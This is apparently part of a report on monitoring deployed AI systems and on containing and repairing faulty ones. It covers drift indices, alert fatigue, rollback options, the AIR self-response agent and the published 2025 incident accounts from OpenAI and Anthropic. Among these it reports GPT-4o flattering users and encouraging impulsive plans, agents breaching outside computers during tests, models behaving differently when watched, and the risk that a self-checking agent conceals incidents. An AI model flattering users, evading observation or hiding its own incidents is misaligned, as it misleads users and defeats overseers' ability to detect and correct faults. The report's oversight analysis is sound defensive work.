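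| Assessed income | Baseline share | Share after the update | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the limit | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Just below the limit | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Above the limit (refused) | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 needs a closer look, and a value above 0.25 indicates a major shift. Refusals have doubled in this example, yet the index is still in the middle range. A smaller fault may go unflagged. If the update had pushed only 1% of claimants over the limit, half of them from each of the other bands, the index would be about 0.0006, far too low to raise a flag, but a system that handles 100,000 claims would wrongly refuse 1,000 people a day.

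The index also measures change rather than error. It would still be 0.20 if claimants really had earned more, for instance from seasonal work in December. If the fault had been there since the first day, the baseline would include it and the index would stay near zero.

To find out whether a system's decisions are getting worse, an organisation needs verified right answers to compare them with. These are scarce, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST based on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants complained of a lack of good reference data, and one of the reviewed papers describes verified answers as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable.

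### Periodic review of logs

An agency can find some of the missing answers by going back through its logs. Suppose caseworkers check 200 randomly chosen decisions against the original documents every week. This gives a rough estimate of the error rate that does not depend on who complained or which cases a monitor flagged. If 1% of decisions are wrong, about one weekly sample in seven will contain no errors, so it may take several weeks for a doubling of the error rate to stand out.

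Log review can also reveal a pattern that no single file shows. For example, a caseworker reading the benefits log might find that every refusal reversed since Monday concerned a part-time worker. Barach's audit has a batch mode for this purpose that processes all the decisions from a period, reports the selection rate for each group and ranks the flagged cases for review.

This is only possible if the log contains, for each decision, the data the software used, its output, the software version and any later correction. Often nobody has all of this in one place. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier to monitoring. The agency may hold the claims and letters while its supplier holds the model's logs, and the supplier may be legally unable to share those logs because they contain personal data. Removing names helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues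 cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

### Reports from staff and the public

People notice faults that no monitor was designed to detect. If a system records a part-time cleaner as earning a surgeon's salary, a caseworker may realise that this is unlikely, and the cleaner knows what she earns. Such reports are usually slow, because a claimant can complain only after she receives the decision. But they may be the only signal of harm that is spread thinly over many people. Sidhu and colleagues say the companies involved may have no way to detect such harm. Clusters of successful appeals with the same cause are a similar signal.

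Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. Eight described bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security weaknesses but are of little use to a claimant whose income a system has misread. The survey covers only what the companies publish, and their internal practice may be better.

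Even where people have a way to report problems, the reports received are likely to be unrepresentative. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. Some people may find reporting too much trouble or not know that they can do it. The benefits agency could make errors easier to report if its refusal letters showed the income figure the software used and a telephone number to call if that figure is wrong.

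### Monitors and people at Microsoft

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the incident detection people did at Microsoft, which runs services such as Azure OpenAI that let other companies use GPT models. They took records from Microsoft's internal incident database from June 2020 to February 2024, keeping only incidents that engineers had already mitigated or resolved. They identified hundreds of thousands of AI incidents by the name of the service or by words such as "GPT" in the title, and drew an equal number from other cloud services for comparison. They also read a smaller set of high-severity incidents by hand to establish symptoms and causes.

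| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people, not monitors, reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor-raised incidents | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among human-reported incidents | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-raised incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The researchers attribute the difference in detection partly to immaturity. Nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from monitors for other kinds of service. Such monitors measure response times, failed calls and similar quantities. One raises a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. The faulty income check would never trigger it, because every call succeeds and returns a wrong answer.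 Invalid outputs, a category that includes the filter malfunctions, made up 14.5% of the high-severity AI incidents, and users often identified them.

An alert from a good monitor is more useful to engineers than a complaint. The alert from the 4% monitor included a count of failures by type and a link to a troubleshooting guide, and the on-call engineer could see at once that an application's credentials had expired. Monitor-raised incidents reached the right team on the first attempt 90.7% of the time, while engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported. Engineers also mitigated the monitor-raised incidents faster. More monitors might not have shortened the other incidents, though, because the incidents that monitors detect are probably easier to diagnose.

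AI incidents took longer to mitigate, regardless of the type of fix. The ratio of the two average times is 1.72, although the paper gives it as 1.83. Microsoft withheld the real durations, so outsiders cannot tell whether one unit of reported time is an hour or a day.

The study covers one company, and the data end in early 2024, when many of the services were new. The 38.3% is a share of reported incidents. Wrong answers that neither a monitor nor a person noticed are not in the database, so the true share that monitors missed is probably higher.

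Monitoring has presumably improved since then, but no later study appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest is *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classifies 156 high-severity incidents in large-scale language model services as problems with infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) or operations. Its research questions cover types of failure, effective mitigations and trends over time, but not whether a monitor or a person raised the alarm. Sidhu and colleagues still relied on the 38.3% figure in 2026.

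### How many flags staff can check

Monitors can produce flags much faster than people can read them, and the problem is worst when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day, of which 1%, or 1,000, are wrong. An automated check flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. That produces 5,750 flags a day, of which 800 (13.9%) are real errors and 4,950 are false alarms. At six minutes per flag, reviewing them would take 575 hours, or eight hours a day for 72 people.

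The check is reasonably accurate, but most of its flags are false alarms because there are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. In general, if a share p of decisions is wrong, and the check flags a share s of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, the share of flags that identify wrong decisions is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). The table shows the effect of changing one of these three numbers.

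| Change to the example | Flags a day | Real errors flagged | Share of flags that are real | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,750 | 800 | 13.9% | 575 |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% of correct decisions | 1,790 | 800 | 44.7% | 179 |
| Detection rises from 80% to 95% of wrong decisions | 5,900 | 950 | 16.1% | 590 |
| Wrong decisions fall from 1% to 0.1% of the total | 5,075 | 80 | 1.6% | 508 |

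Cutting false alarms saves almost 400 hours a day without losing any detected errors. Better detection finds another 150 errors for 15 extra hours of work, which is worthwhile but doesn't shorten the queue. Engineers can rarely change one rate without changing the other. If they raise the threshold for a flag, they get fewer false alarms but miss more errors. In the last row, where the system itself improves, reviewers spend nearly as long on the queue but find only one real error in about 63 flags. A manager might well conclude that the check is no longer worth the money.

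An organisation that can't spare 575 hours a day has to leave some flags unread. With 100 hours a day, staff could examine 1,000 of the 5,750. If they picked these at random, they would reach about 139 of the day's 1,000 errors, and the backlog would grow by 4,750 flags. Ranking flags by likely harm works better than picking at random, and a quick second check that discards obvious false alarms also helps. All these figures depend on reviewers recognising the errors they see, which an organisation should not take for granted.

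At Microsoft, 11.0% of monitor-raised incidents turned out to be false. The equivalent figure in this example is 86.1%, not the 5%, which is the share of correct decisions that trigger a flag. Microsoft's monitors probably did so much better because they raise incidents about failing services and do not have to judge each output.

### What too many alerts do to attention

Hospitals have long experience of such queues. Their software alerts clinicians when, for example, a new prescription may interact with a drug the patient already takes. Clinicians can override an alert, here meaning that they go ahead despite it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of older studies, gives override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. At one large academic medical centre, clinicians received an average of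 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classed 92% of these as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. The redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians who get repeated false alarms start to override alerts out of habit, including alerts that could have prevented harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift described themselves as less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. This result is only suggestive, because the nurses assessed their own vigilance,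 the study compared them at one point in time, and wards with more alerts may also have had sicker patients or fewer staff.

A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a clinician who overrides 92% of alerts may have made no mistakes. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of its 1,243 appearances (59.6%), but in 650 of those cases they chose as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Their answers don't show whether they did so. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers against relying on the override rate alone. It recommends that they also track how many alerts each role receives, how many require action,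 how quickly staff respond, the reasons they give and what happens to patients afterwards.

People sometimes ignore alerts because the alerts are badly timed or designed. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a patient's medicines at admission that appears by mistake if the doctor starts the process before the pharmacist has finished. Training the doctor to pay more attention would not help, because the alert is wrong.

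If 13.9% of a benefits agency's flags were real, the agency would be in a similar position to the medical centre, where about 8% of alerts mattered. The agency could test its reviewers by placing a few known errors in the queue each week and counting how many they find. This measures attention more directly than an override rate does.

### Gaps in monitoring practice

Workshop participants in the study by Rao and colleagues wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, but they had no agreed way to set the baseline for measuring deviations. They also disagreed about timing, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Some suggested checking systems after certain events as well as on a schedule. For the benefits agency, that could mean a review after each software update and each change in the benefit rules.

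It is also unclear how human review can keep up as systems grow. Participants asked how to combine human reviewers with language models that grade other models' outputs. A grading model costs less per case and does not tire, but it produces false alarms and may make the same errors as the model it grades if the two are similar. The most capable models may also behave differently when observed.

Organisations that buy their AI systems are less able to monitor them. Participants described suppliers that release new features faster than customers can set up monitoring for them, and outside applications whose use of data the customer cannot inspect. An agency could address some of these problems in the contract, for example by requiring notice of every model change and access to the logs of its own cases.

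The NIST report collects comments from practitioners and researchers, mostly about generative AI. It is good evidence of what people in the field find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. One complaint, which applies to every signal, fast or slow, was that it was often unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly, or who had the authority to act on it. If the refusal rate doubles on a Saturday night, the on-call engineer needs to know whether she may switch off the income check herself or has to wait for a manager on Monday.

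## How a faulty AI system is contained and restored

At nine on Saturday evening, the benefits agency's on-call engineer gets an alert that refusals have doubled since Monday's software update. She opens ten refused claims and finds that in eight of them, the software's monthly income figure is exactly twelve times the one the claimant gave. The alert is now a confirmed incident, and the next payment run is on Monday morning.

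According to In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system while the cause is unknown. One test of readiness in IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an article for privacy professionals, is whether staff know who can make the "no-go" decision to pause or stop operations.

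### From the alert to the review

The engineer first gives the incident a provisional severity rating based on its impact, its urgency and whether the harm can be reversed. Hundreds of households may miss their rent, and more refusals go out every hour, so she chooses the highest level even though the software shows no technical failure. She then calls the incident lead, who coordinates the response and leaves the debugging to others.

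In this example a supplier hosts and updates the software. The table shows one workable way to divide the work.

| Step | Who decides | Deployer (the agency) | Provider (the supplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | On-call engineer, then incident lead | Estimates how many claimants have lost money | Checks whether other customers have the same fault |
| Evidence | Incident lead | Copies claims, decisions and letters | Copies the faulty version, its settings and its logs |
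| Containment | Incident lead; a senior manager for a full shutdown | Holds refusal letters, moves claims to staff | Disables the feature or restores the old version |
| Diagnosis | Provider's technical lead | Supplies examples of wrong refusals | Reproduces the fault and traces its cause |
| Repair | Provider, with the agency's consent if the repair affects how benefit rules apply | Confirms what the rules require | Changes the code, data or model |
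| Test | A tester who did not make the repair | Runs its own past claims | Runs its standard tests |
| Return to service | Manager responsible for housing benefit | Sets the conditions and watches the first results | Releases the repaired version in stages |
| Post-incident review | A chair from outside the response team | Examines detection and the effect on claimants | Examines the cause and the release process |

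Large AI developers describe similar roles. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's description of its own plans, which include response leads, escalation thresholds and on-call rotations across several departments. The description doesn't show how well these plans work.

The lead needs copies of the faulty version and its data before anyone changes them, because a rollback may overwrite both. If copying would take hours, the agency can hold the refusal letters first, which stops most of the harm without destroying any evidence. Some evidence has to be recorded before an incident. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of the May 2026 workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that investigations of AI agents fail unless the organisation had already captured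 enough information to reproduce what happened. For a language model, that would include the exact version, the prompt, the settings and any documents the model retrieved.

The division of duties depends on the contract between the agency and its supplier. If only the supplier can disable the income check and its support desk closes at weekends, the agency's lead can't get the check disabled until the desk reopens. NIST advises organisations to verify their contingency processes for important third-party systems. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to suspend it and inform the provider. Article 20 will require the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply. The EU has postponed both articles to December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the agency has to secure most of these protections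 through its contract.

Shared plans for such cases are still scarce. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank possible work on AI security. The experts ranked response frameworks and playbooks for complicated AI supply chains third for cost-effectiveness.

### Ways to contain the fault

The agency has five main options, and the fastest is not always the least harmful.

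| Option | Speed | Harm it stops | Harm it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature (switch off the income check) | Minutes, if a switch exists | All errors from the check | The agency pays some people who earn too much, unless staff check incomes by hand |
| Raise a threshold (refuse only if income is far above the limit) | Minutes | Very little in this case | Some correct refusals become payments |
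| Send cases to people (hold every refusal for a caseworker) | Minutes to hold, days to find staff | Most wrong refusals, if caseworkers recognise them | Delay for everyone in the queue |
| Roll back | Minutes to hours, if the old version is ready | All errors that the update introduced | Old faults return and other improvements disappear |
| Shut down | Minutes | All further automated errors | No decisions for anyone until staff take over |

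Raising the threshold helps when the wrong outputs are mostly close to it. An income overstated twelvefold is usually far above any threshold the agency could sensibly set, so most of the wrong refusals would continue.

Human review is limited by the number of caseworkers available. Suppose the software makes 2,000 decisions a day and now refuses 40% of claims. Checking those 800 refusals at 20 minutes each would take 267 hours, a full day's work for 33 people. The agency could leave refusals in a queue over the weekend, but claimants would still be without payment while they waited.

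Rolling back is usually the best choice for a fault that began with an update, but it requires an old version that still runs and works with the systems around it. If benefit rates rose on the day of the update, for example, the old version would pay everyone the old rates. The choice is harder with AI agents. At the same NIST workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services described responders who have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, rolling back a model and isolating a collection of documents that the model consults, while other systems depend on the agent, the model and the documents. Stopping an agent halfway may leave a payment sent but not recorded.

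The options can also be combined. The on-call engineer can hold all refusals at 9.10 pm, ask the supplier to restore the old version overnight, and release the held claims to that version on Sunday.

In outcome Manage 2.4, NIST covers the more drastic measures, using the verbs supersede, disengage and deactivate. It explains superseding as bypassing but doesn't define the other two separately. In the benefits office, caseworkers might supersede the income check by using their own figure, engineers might disengage it so that its result no longer affects claims, and the agency might deactivate the whole system. NIST gives five circumstances that may call for such measures:

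- the system has reached the end of its life
- its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance
- the organisation lacks the capacity to reduce the risks adequately
- the feasible remedies don't meet legal or other standards
- monitoring reveals an imminent risk that nobody can reduce in time.

NIST also advises organisations to keep backup systems and to work out in advance how a shutdown would affect other systems. It sets no numerical thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own. The benefits agency might decide, for example, that the on-call engineer may hold refusals whenever their share of the day's decisions rises by half.

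### Deployment corrections for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models face a version of the same choice, with far more users and less idea of what those users are doing. O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed an early framework for them in *Deployment Corrections*. It covers cases where a dangerous capability or use comes to light only after release, and follows a four-stage process adapted from NIST's 2012 incident guide. The corrections fall into five groups:

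1. Restrictions on users, such as blocking particular accounts or admitting only approved ones.
2. Limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour.
3. Restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far a model can act on its own.
4. Restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications.
5. Shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing a model from the market to deleting it.

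Two of the paper's invented cases illustrate the choice between restricting access to a model and withdrawing it. In the first, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users build autonomous agents that are soon used in a political destabilisation campaign. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to learn how to defeat the filters on another company's model. That company considers keeping approved customers connected, but this would work only if it knew who was behind each account. Because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, it withdraws the model completely.

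O'Brien and colleagues expect shutdown to become harder as customers come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. A developer that shuts down a widely used model may break its customers' software and lose those customers to a competitor. They recommend that contracts permit corrections, that service guarantees include exceptions for emergencies, and that developers and safety-critical customers arrange a fallback, such as an older model or human staff.

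The paper does not recommend who should have the authority to stop a system, but it offers two considerations. The first is that automatic action suits immediate and irreversible harm, such as the output of instructions for a pathogen, while people are needed for faults that no threshold was set to detect. The second is that authority can be shared. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to stop production. An agency could similarly let any on-call engineer stop the software but require a senior manager's approval to restart it, because a mistaken restart could repeat the harm, while a mistaken stop would only lose a few hours.

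Some of the same researchers restated the proposal in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which stresses that corrections depend on thresholds and continuous logging. Neither paper tests the framework on real incidents. Most of the measures also work only if the developer controls access to the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't block their accounts or switch off their copies.

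### Repairing the cause

Restoring service and correcting the cause are separate jobs. In a Microsoft study, Chen and colleagues classified high-severity incidents in generative AI services by cause and by the measure that ended them. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes.

| Fix | Share of incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc measures | 22.4% | Slowing down one customer's requests |
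| Recovery without intervention | 19.7% | An automatic retry succeeds |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Returning to an earlier inference engine |
| Configuration change | 13.0% | Allowing more time before a request fails |
| Infrastructure change | 12.1% | Adding or restarting machines |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% | Rewriting a prompt |
| Code change | 7.6% | Removing invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions |

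Engineers preferred faster measures because a code change has to go through design, testing and release. The study recorded how engineers ended the immediate trouble, and they may have corrected the code later, so the two percentages don't show how many bugs Microsoft left in place.

The study is less informative about errors that a model has learned, because none of its five categories of cause (infrastructure, configuration, code, customers' misuse and operators' mistakes) covers faulty training. Such errors are the hardest to repair. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the line that treats annual earnings as monthly and correct it. If the agency's software had instead learned to read payslips from examples, nearly all of them monthly, no single line would contain the mistake. Engineers would have to infer the cause from the pattern of errors, collect annual payslips and retrain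 the model.

Diagnosis can go wrong because different causes can produce the same symptom. Chen and colleagues found that faulty graphics processors can make a model return gibberish. A team that blamed the training data would retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it.

Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A model that now reads annual payslips correctly may start to misread weekly ones. The overall error rate can hide this. Suppose the old and new versions each get 200 of 10,000 test claims wrong, but only 120 of those errors are the same. The error rate is unchanged, but the new version gets 80 claims wrong that the old one decided correctly. Testers therefore need to compare the versions claim by claim, and group by group, on past cases with verified answers.

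O'Brien and colleagues warn that repairing a frontier model may cause new faults. They also note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its responses, steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. A user with a new kind of prompt may be able to get the same output again. They therefore set an extremely high bar for re-releasing a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, including testing that ideally involves outsiders.

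NIST recommends setting criteria for redeployment and retiring components that can't meet them. A benefits agency, for example, might run the repaired version of its system beside the old one for a week without letting it decide any claims, then give it 5% of new claims, and return it to full service only if caseworkers find no rise in errors.

### Decisions that remain after a rollback

A rollback changes only the decisions made after it. A fault milder than the one that doubled refusals could easily go unnoticed for longer. Suppose the agency's software makes 2,000 decisions a day, and a faulty version runs for nine days before engineers roll it back in 40 minutes. The 18,000 decisions from those nine days still stand. A faster rollback would hardly have helped, because the software makes only about 56 decisions in 40 minutes if claims arrive evenly through the day.

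The agency can start by rescoring the claims, which means running them through the restored version and comparing the results. It should use the information as it stood on the day of each decision, because a claimant may have changed jobs since. If 7% of the outcomes change, 1,260 claims go to human review. At 20 minutes each, they take 420 hours, or just over two weeks for five people. Reviewers should begin with refusals that rescoring turned into approvals, since those claimants may be without money.

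People have to decide which answer is right because the restored version also makes mistakes, and the faulty version may have improved on it in other respects. Some of the 1,260 original decisions will turn out to be correct. If the system gives different answers on different runs, some outcomes could also change by chance. For example, if running the same version twice changes 2% of outcomes, chance could account for about 360 changes among the 18,000 claims.

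Rescoring also misses several kinds of harm:

- Both versions may make the same error, for instance by applying the same unlawful rule.
- A wrong tax record produces the same wrong answer twice.
- A claim may stay approved while the amount changes, and a comparison of approvals and refusals won't show this.
- Some people gave up before they received a decision, so there is nothing to rescore.
- Other offices may have relied on a refusal, for example to cancel a discount.

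Caseworkers could look for errors of the first three kinds by checking a random sample of the 16,740 claims whose outcomes did not change. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 167 more wrong decisions. The agency should also mark all 18,000 records as suspect, or engineers may later train a new model on the faulty decisions.

Correcting a decision doesn't necessarily undo its effects. If the cleaner's landlord evicted her during the nine days, paying her the missed benefit won't get her flat back. The incident lead therefore needs someone with authority over compensation, as well as engineers.

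### Closing the incident

The agency should keep the incident open until it has dealt with the last affected claim, even if the software has been working properly for weeks. Otherwise the engineers' queue will look clear while claimants are still waiting.

The post-incident review should explain both the fault and the nine days. O'Brien and colleagues want reviewers to establish the root cause and why earlier risk assessment missed it, and suggest having auditors or even competitors check the account. In the agency's case, reviewers might find that its tests included no part-time workers and that nobody was monitoring refusals by type of employment. Each proposed change needs an owner and a deadline.

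Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University reports in her abstract for the NIST workshop that AI incident documentation often lacks basic information about the systems and relies on second-hand accounts. An engineer at another agency would learn little from a record that omitted the software version or the kind of claim that went wrong.

### An agent that handles its own incidents

The procedure so far assumes that people have time to act, but an AI agent can delete a file or send a message within seconds. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that makes the agent itself respond. AIR, short for Agent Incident Response, uses rules with three parts:

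1. The trigger names a tool, such as the one that runs Python code. AIR considers the rule only after the agent has used that tool.
2. The check describes an incident in ordinary language, for example that a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. The agent compares the description with its surroundings and its recent actions.
3. The remedy gives instructions for containment and recovery, such as deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files are exposed.

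In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a system file that lists user accounts into a temporary folder. This triggers the rule, so the agent deletes the copy and AIR ends the original task. The agent then writes a new rule, called a guardrail, to block any later plan to copy system files into ordinary folders.

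Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on coding agents, agents that handle objects in a simulated home, and web-browsing agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. They took risky tasks from published test collections, wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in those collections, and judged the outcomes by hand. The table shows their total results across all risk categories.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
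|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 repairable | 535 |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Detection was above 90% for all three. However, 445 of the 567 coding incidents were in categories the researchers treated as irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online, so the agent could only try to prevent a repeat. When the researchers removed the written remedies and let the agent work out its own repair, success fell from 92.3% to 81.0% in the simulated home and from 97.7% to 76.6% in the browser.

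A further test ran samples of tasks through three rounds as the guardrails accumulated. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 in the simulated home. This is encouraging, but guardrails that blocked far too much would produce the same fall. AIR raised no false alarms in separate trials on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but these samples are small. With none in 50, the true false-alarm rate for household tasks could still be nearly 6%. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, and the code agent was not tested for false alarms in this way. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

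A more basic weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also decides whether one has occurred, carries out the remedy and writes the rule to prevent a repeat. Self-checking can still work, because it makes the agent look at the result of its action with a specific question in mind, much as a checklist helps a person find mistakes in their own work. Even in the category where text on the screen misleads the agent into a risky action, the agent detected 11 of 12 incidents.

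But an agent that misunderstands a situation is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks. The agent detected only 19 of 30 incidents involving code that omitted a default case, a common programming error. Xiao and colleagues say such misses occur because the agent often fails to produce the bug at all, but by their own definition the 30 include only tasks that led to an actual incident. Their tests also don't show what would happen if an agent had reason to conceal an incident. In the worked example the remedy deletes the copied file, which a human investigator might have wanted to keep.

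The researchers acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person or a second check. This would not catch an agent that is confidently wrong. A separate model or a fixed program could run the check instead, and a person could approve new guardrails and any remedy that destroys information, but the paper tests neither. If the benefits software used AIR, someone would first have to write a rule about implausible incomes. The same software that had read 12,000 a year as 12,000 a month would then have to decide whether a part-time cleaner could earn that much.

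## How AI laboratories handled incidents in 2025 and 2026

Companies that develop large AI models can also take weeks to recognise a fault in their own systems. Some now publish dated accounts of such incidents, which show how incident response works in practice. The most detailed come from OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude. Of the four cases below, two involve a product that gave worse answers than it should have, and two involve AI agents that broke into outside organisations' computers during testing.

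The companies wrote most of this record and chose which incidents to describe, so it is weak evidence of how often incidents occur. It is better evidence of how long each step took.

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Claude faults, 2025 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Anthropic test breaches, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fault | 24 April | 5 August | 12 May (first unauthorised message between agents); 11 July (breach) | April |
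| First noticed | Before release, by expert testers | Early August, by users | Late May, by staff | 23 July, by staff |
| Containment | 27–28 April | 2–12 September | 19–25 July | 23 July |
| Notice to those affected | 29 April | By 9 September | 20 July | 27 July |
| Repair | Old version back by about 29 April | 4–18 September | Continuing on 26 August | Continuing on 30 July |
| Published review | 2 May | 17 September | 26 August | 30 July |

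### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably pushed the model towards flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes also weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

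Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users went well. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against these results. It went ahead with the release and later described this as the wrong call. The testers could object but evidently could not stop the release, and the review does not identify who made the decision.

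OpenAI contained the fault in two stages. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, then changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) late on Sunday 27 April. This reduced the harm within hours. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI first publicly explained ChatGPT's sycophancy on the night of 29 April, after widespread reports from users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In that explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who found the chatbot oddly enthusiastic could not easily connect this with a new version.

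The rollback did not correct advice the model had already given. OpenAI describes no attempt to find or warn people who had received harmful replies, and with so many users it may have had no practical way to do so. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a badly judged personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the measurements look good. This gives testers' doubts more weight but does not let any tester stop a release.

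### Faults in Claude's answers

Anthropic took much longer to find its faults. From 5 August 2025, it sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. Software changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other could remove the most probable next word from the model's options. Then, on 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

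Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which left few examples to study. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

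The harm was also less evenly spread than the low average suggested. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. In *9th September 2025*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) quotes the notice Anthropic had given users by then, which referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Both figures can be true, but a user reading the notice would probably have underestimated the chance of having been affected.

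One of the faults came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for an error in how the model chose its next word. They removed it on 26 August, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code for a particular type of chip.

Anthropic rolled back the change behind the stray characters on 2 September. It reversed the 26 August change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after more complaints from users. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault there. The fix for the misdirected requests was ready on 4 September but did not reach the last outside platform until 18 September. Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), had marked it as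 resolved the day before.

Anthropic has since promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, which is sensible because users were the first to notice the problem. But the three weeks between the first complaints and the investigation suggest that the company also needed a rule for how many complaints should trigger one. The postmortem does not give such a number or identify who could order a rollback.

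### The attack on Hugging Face

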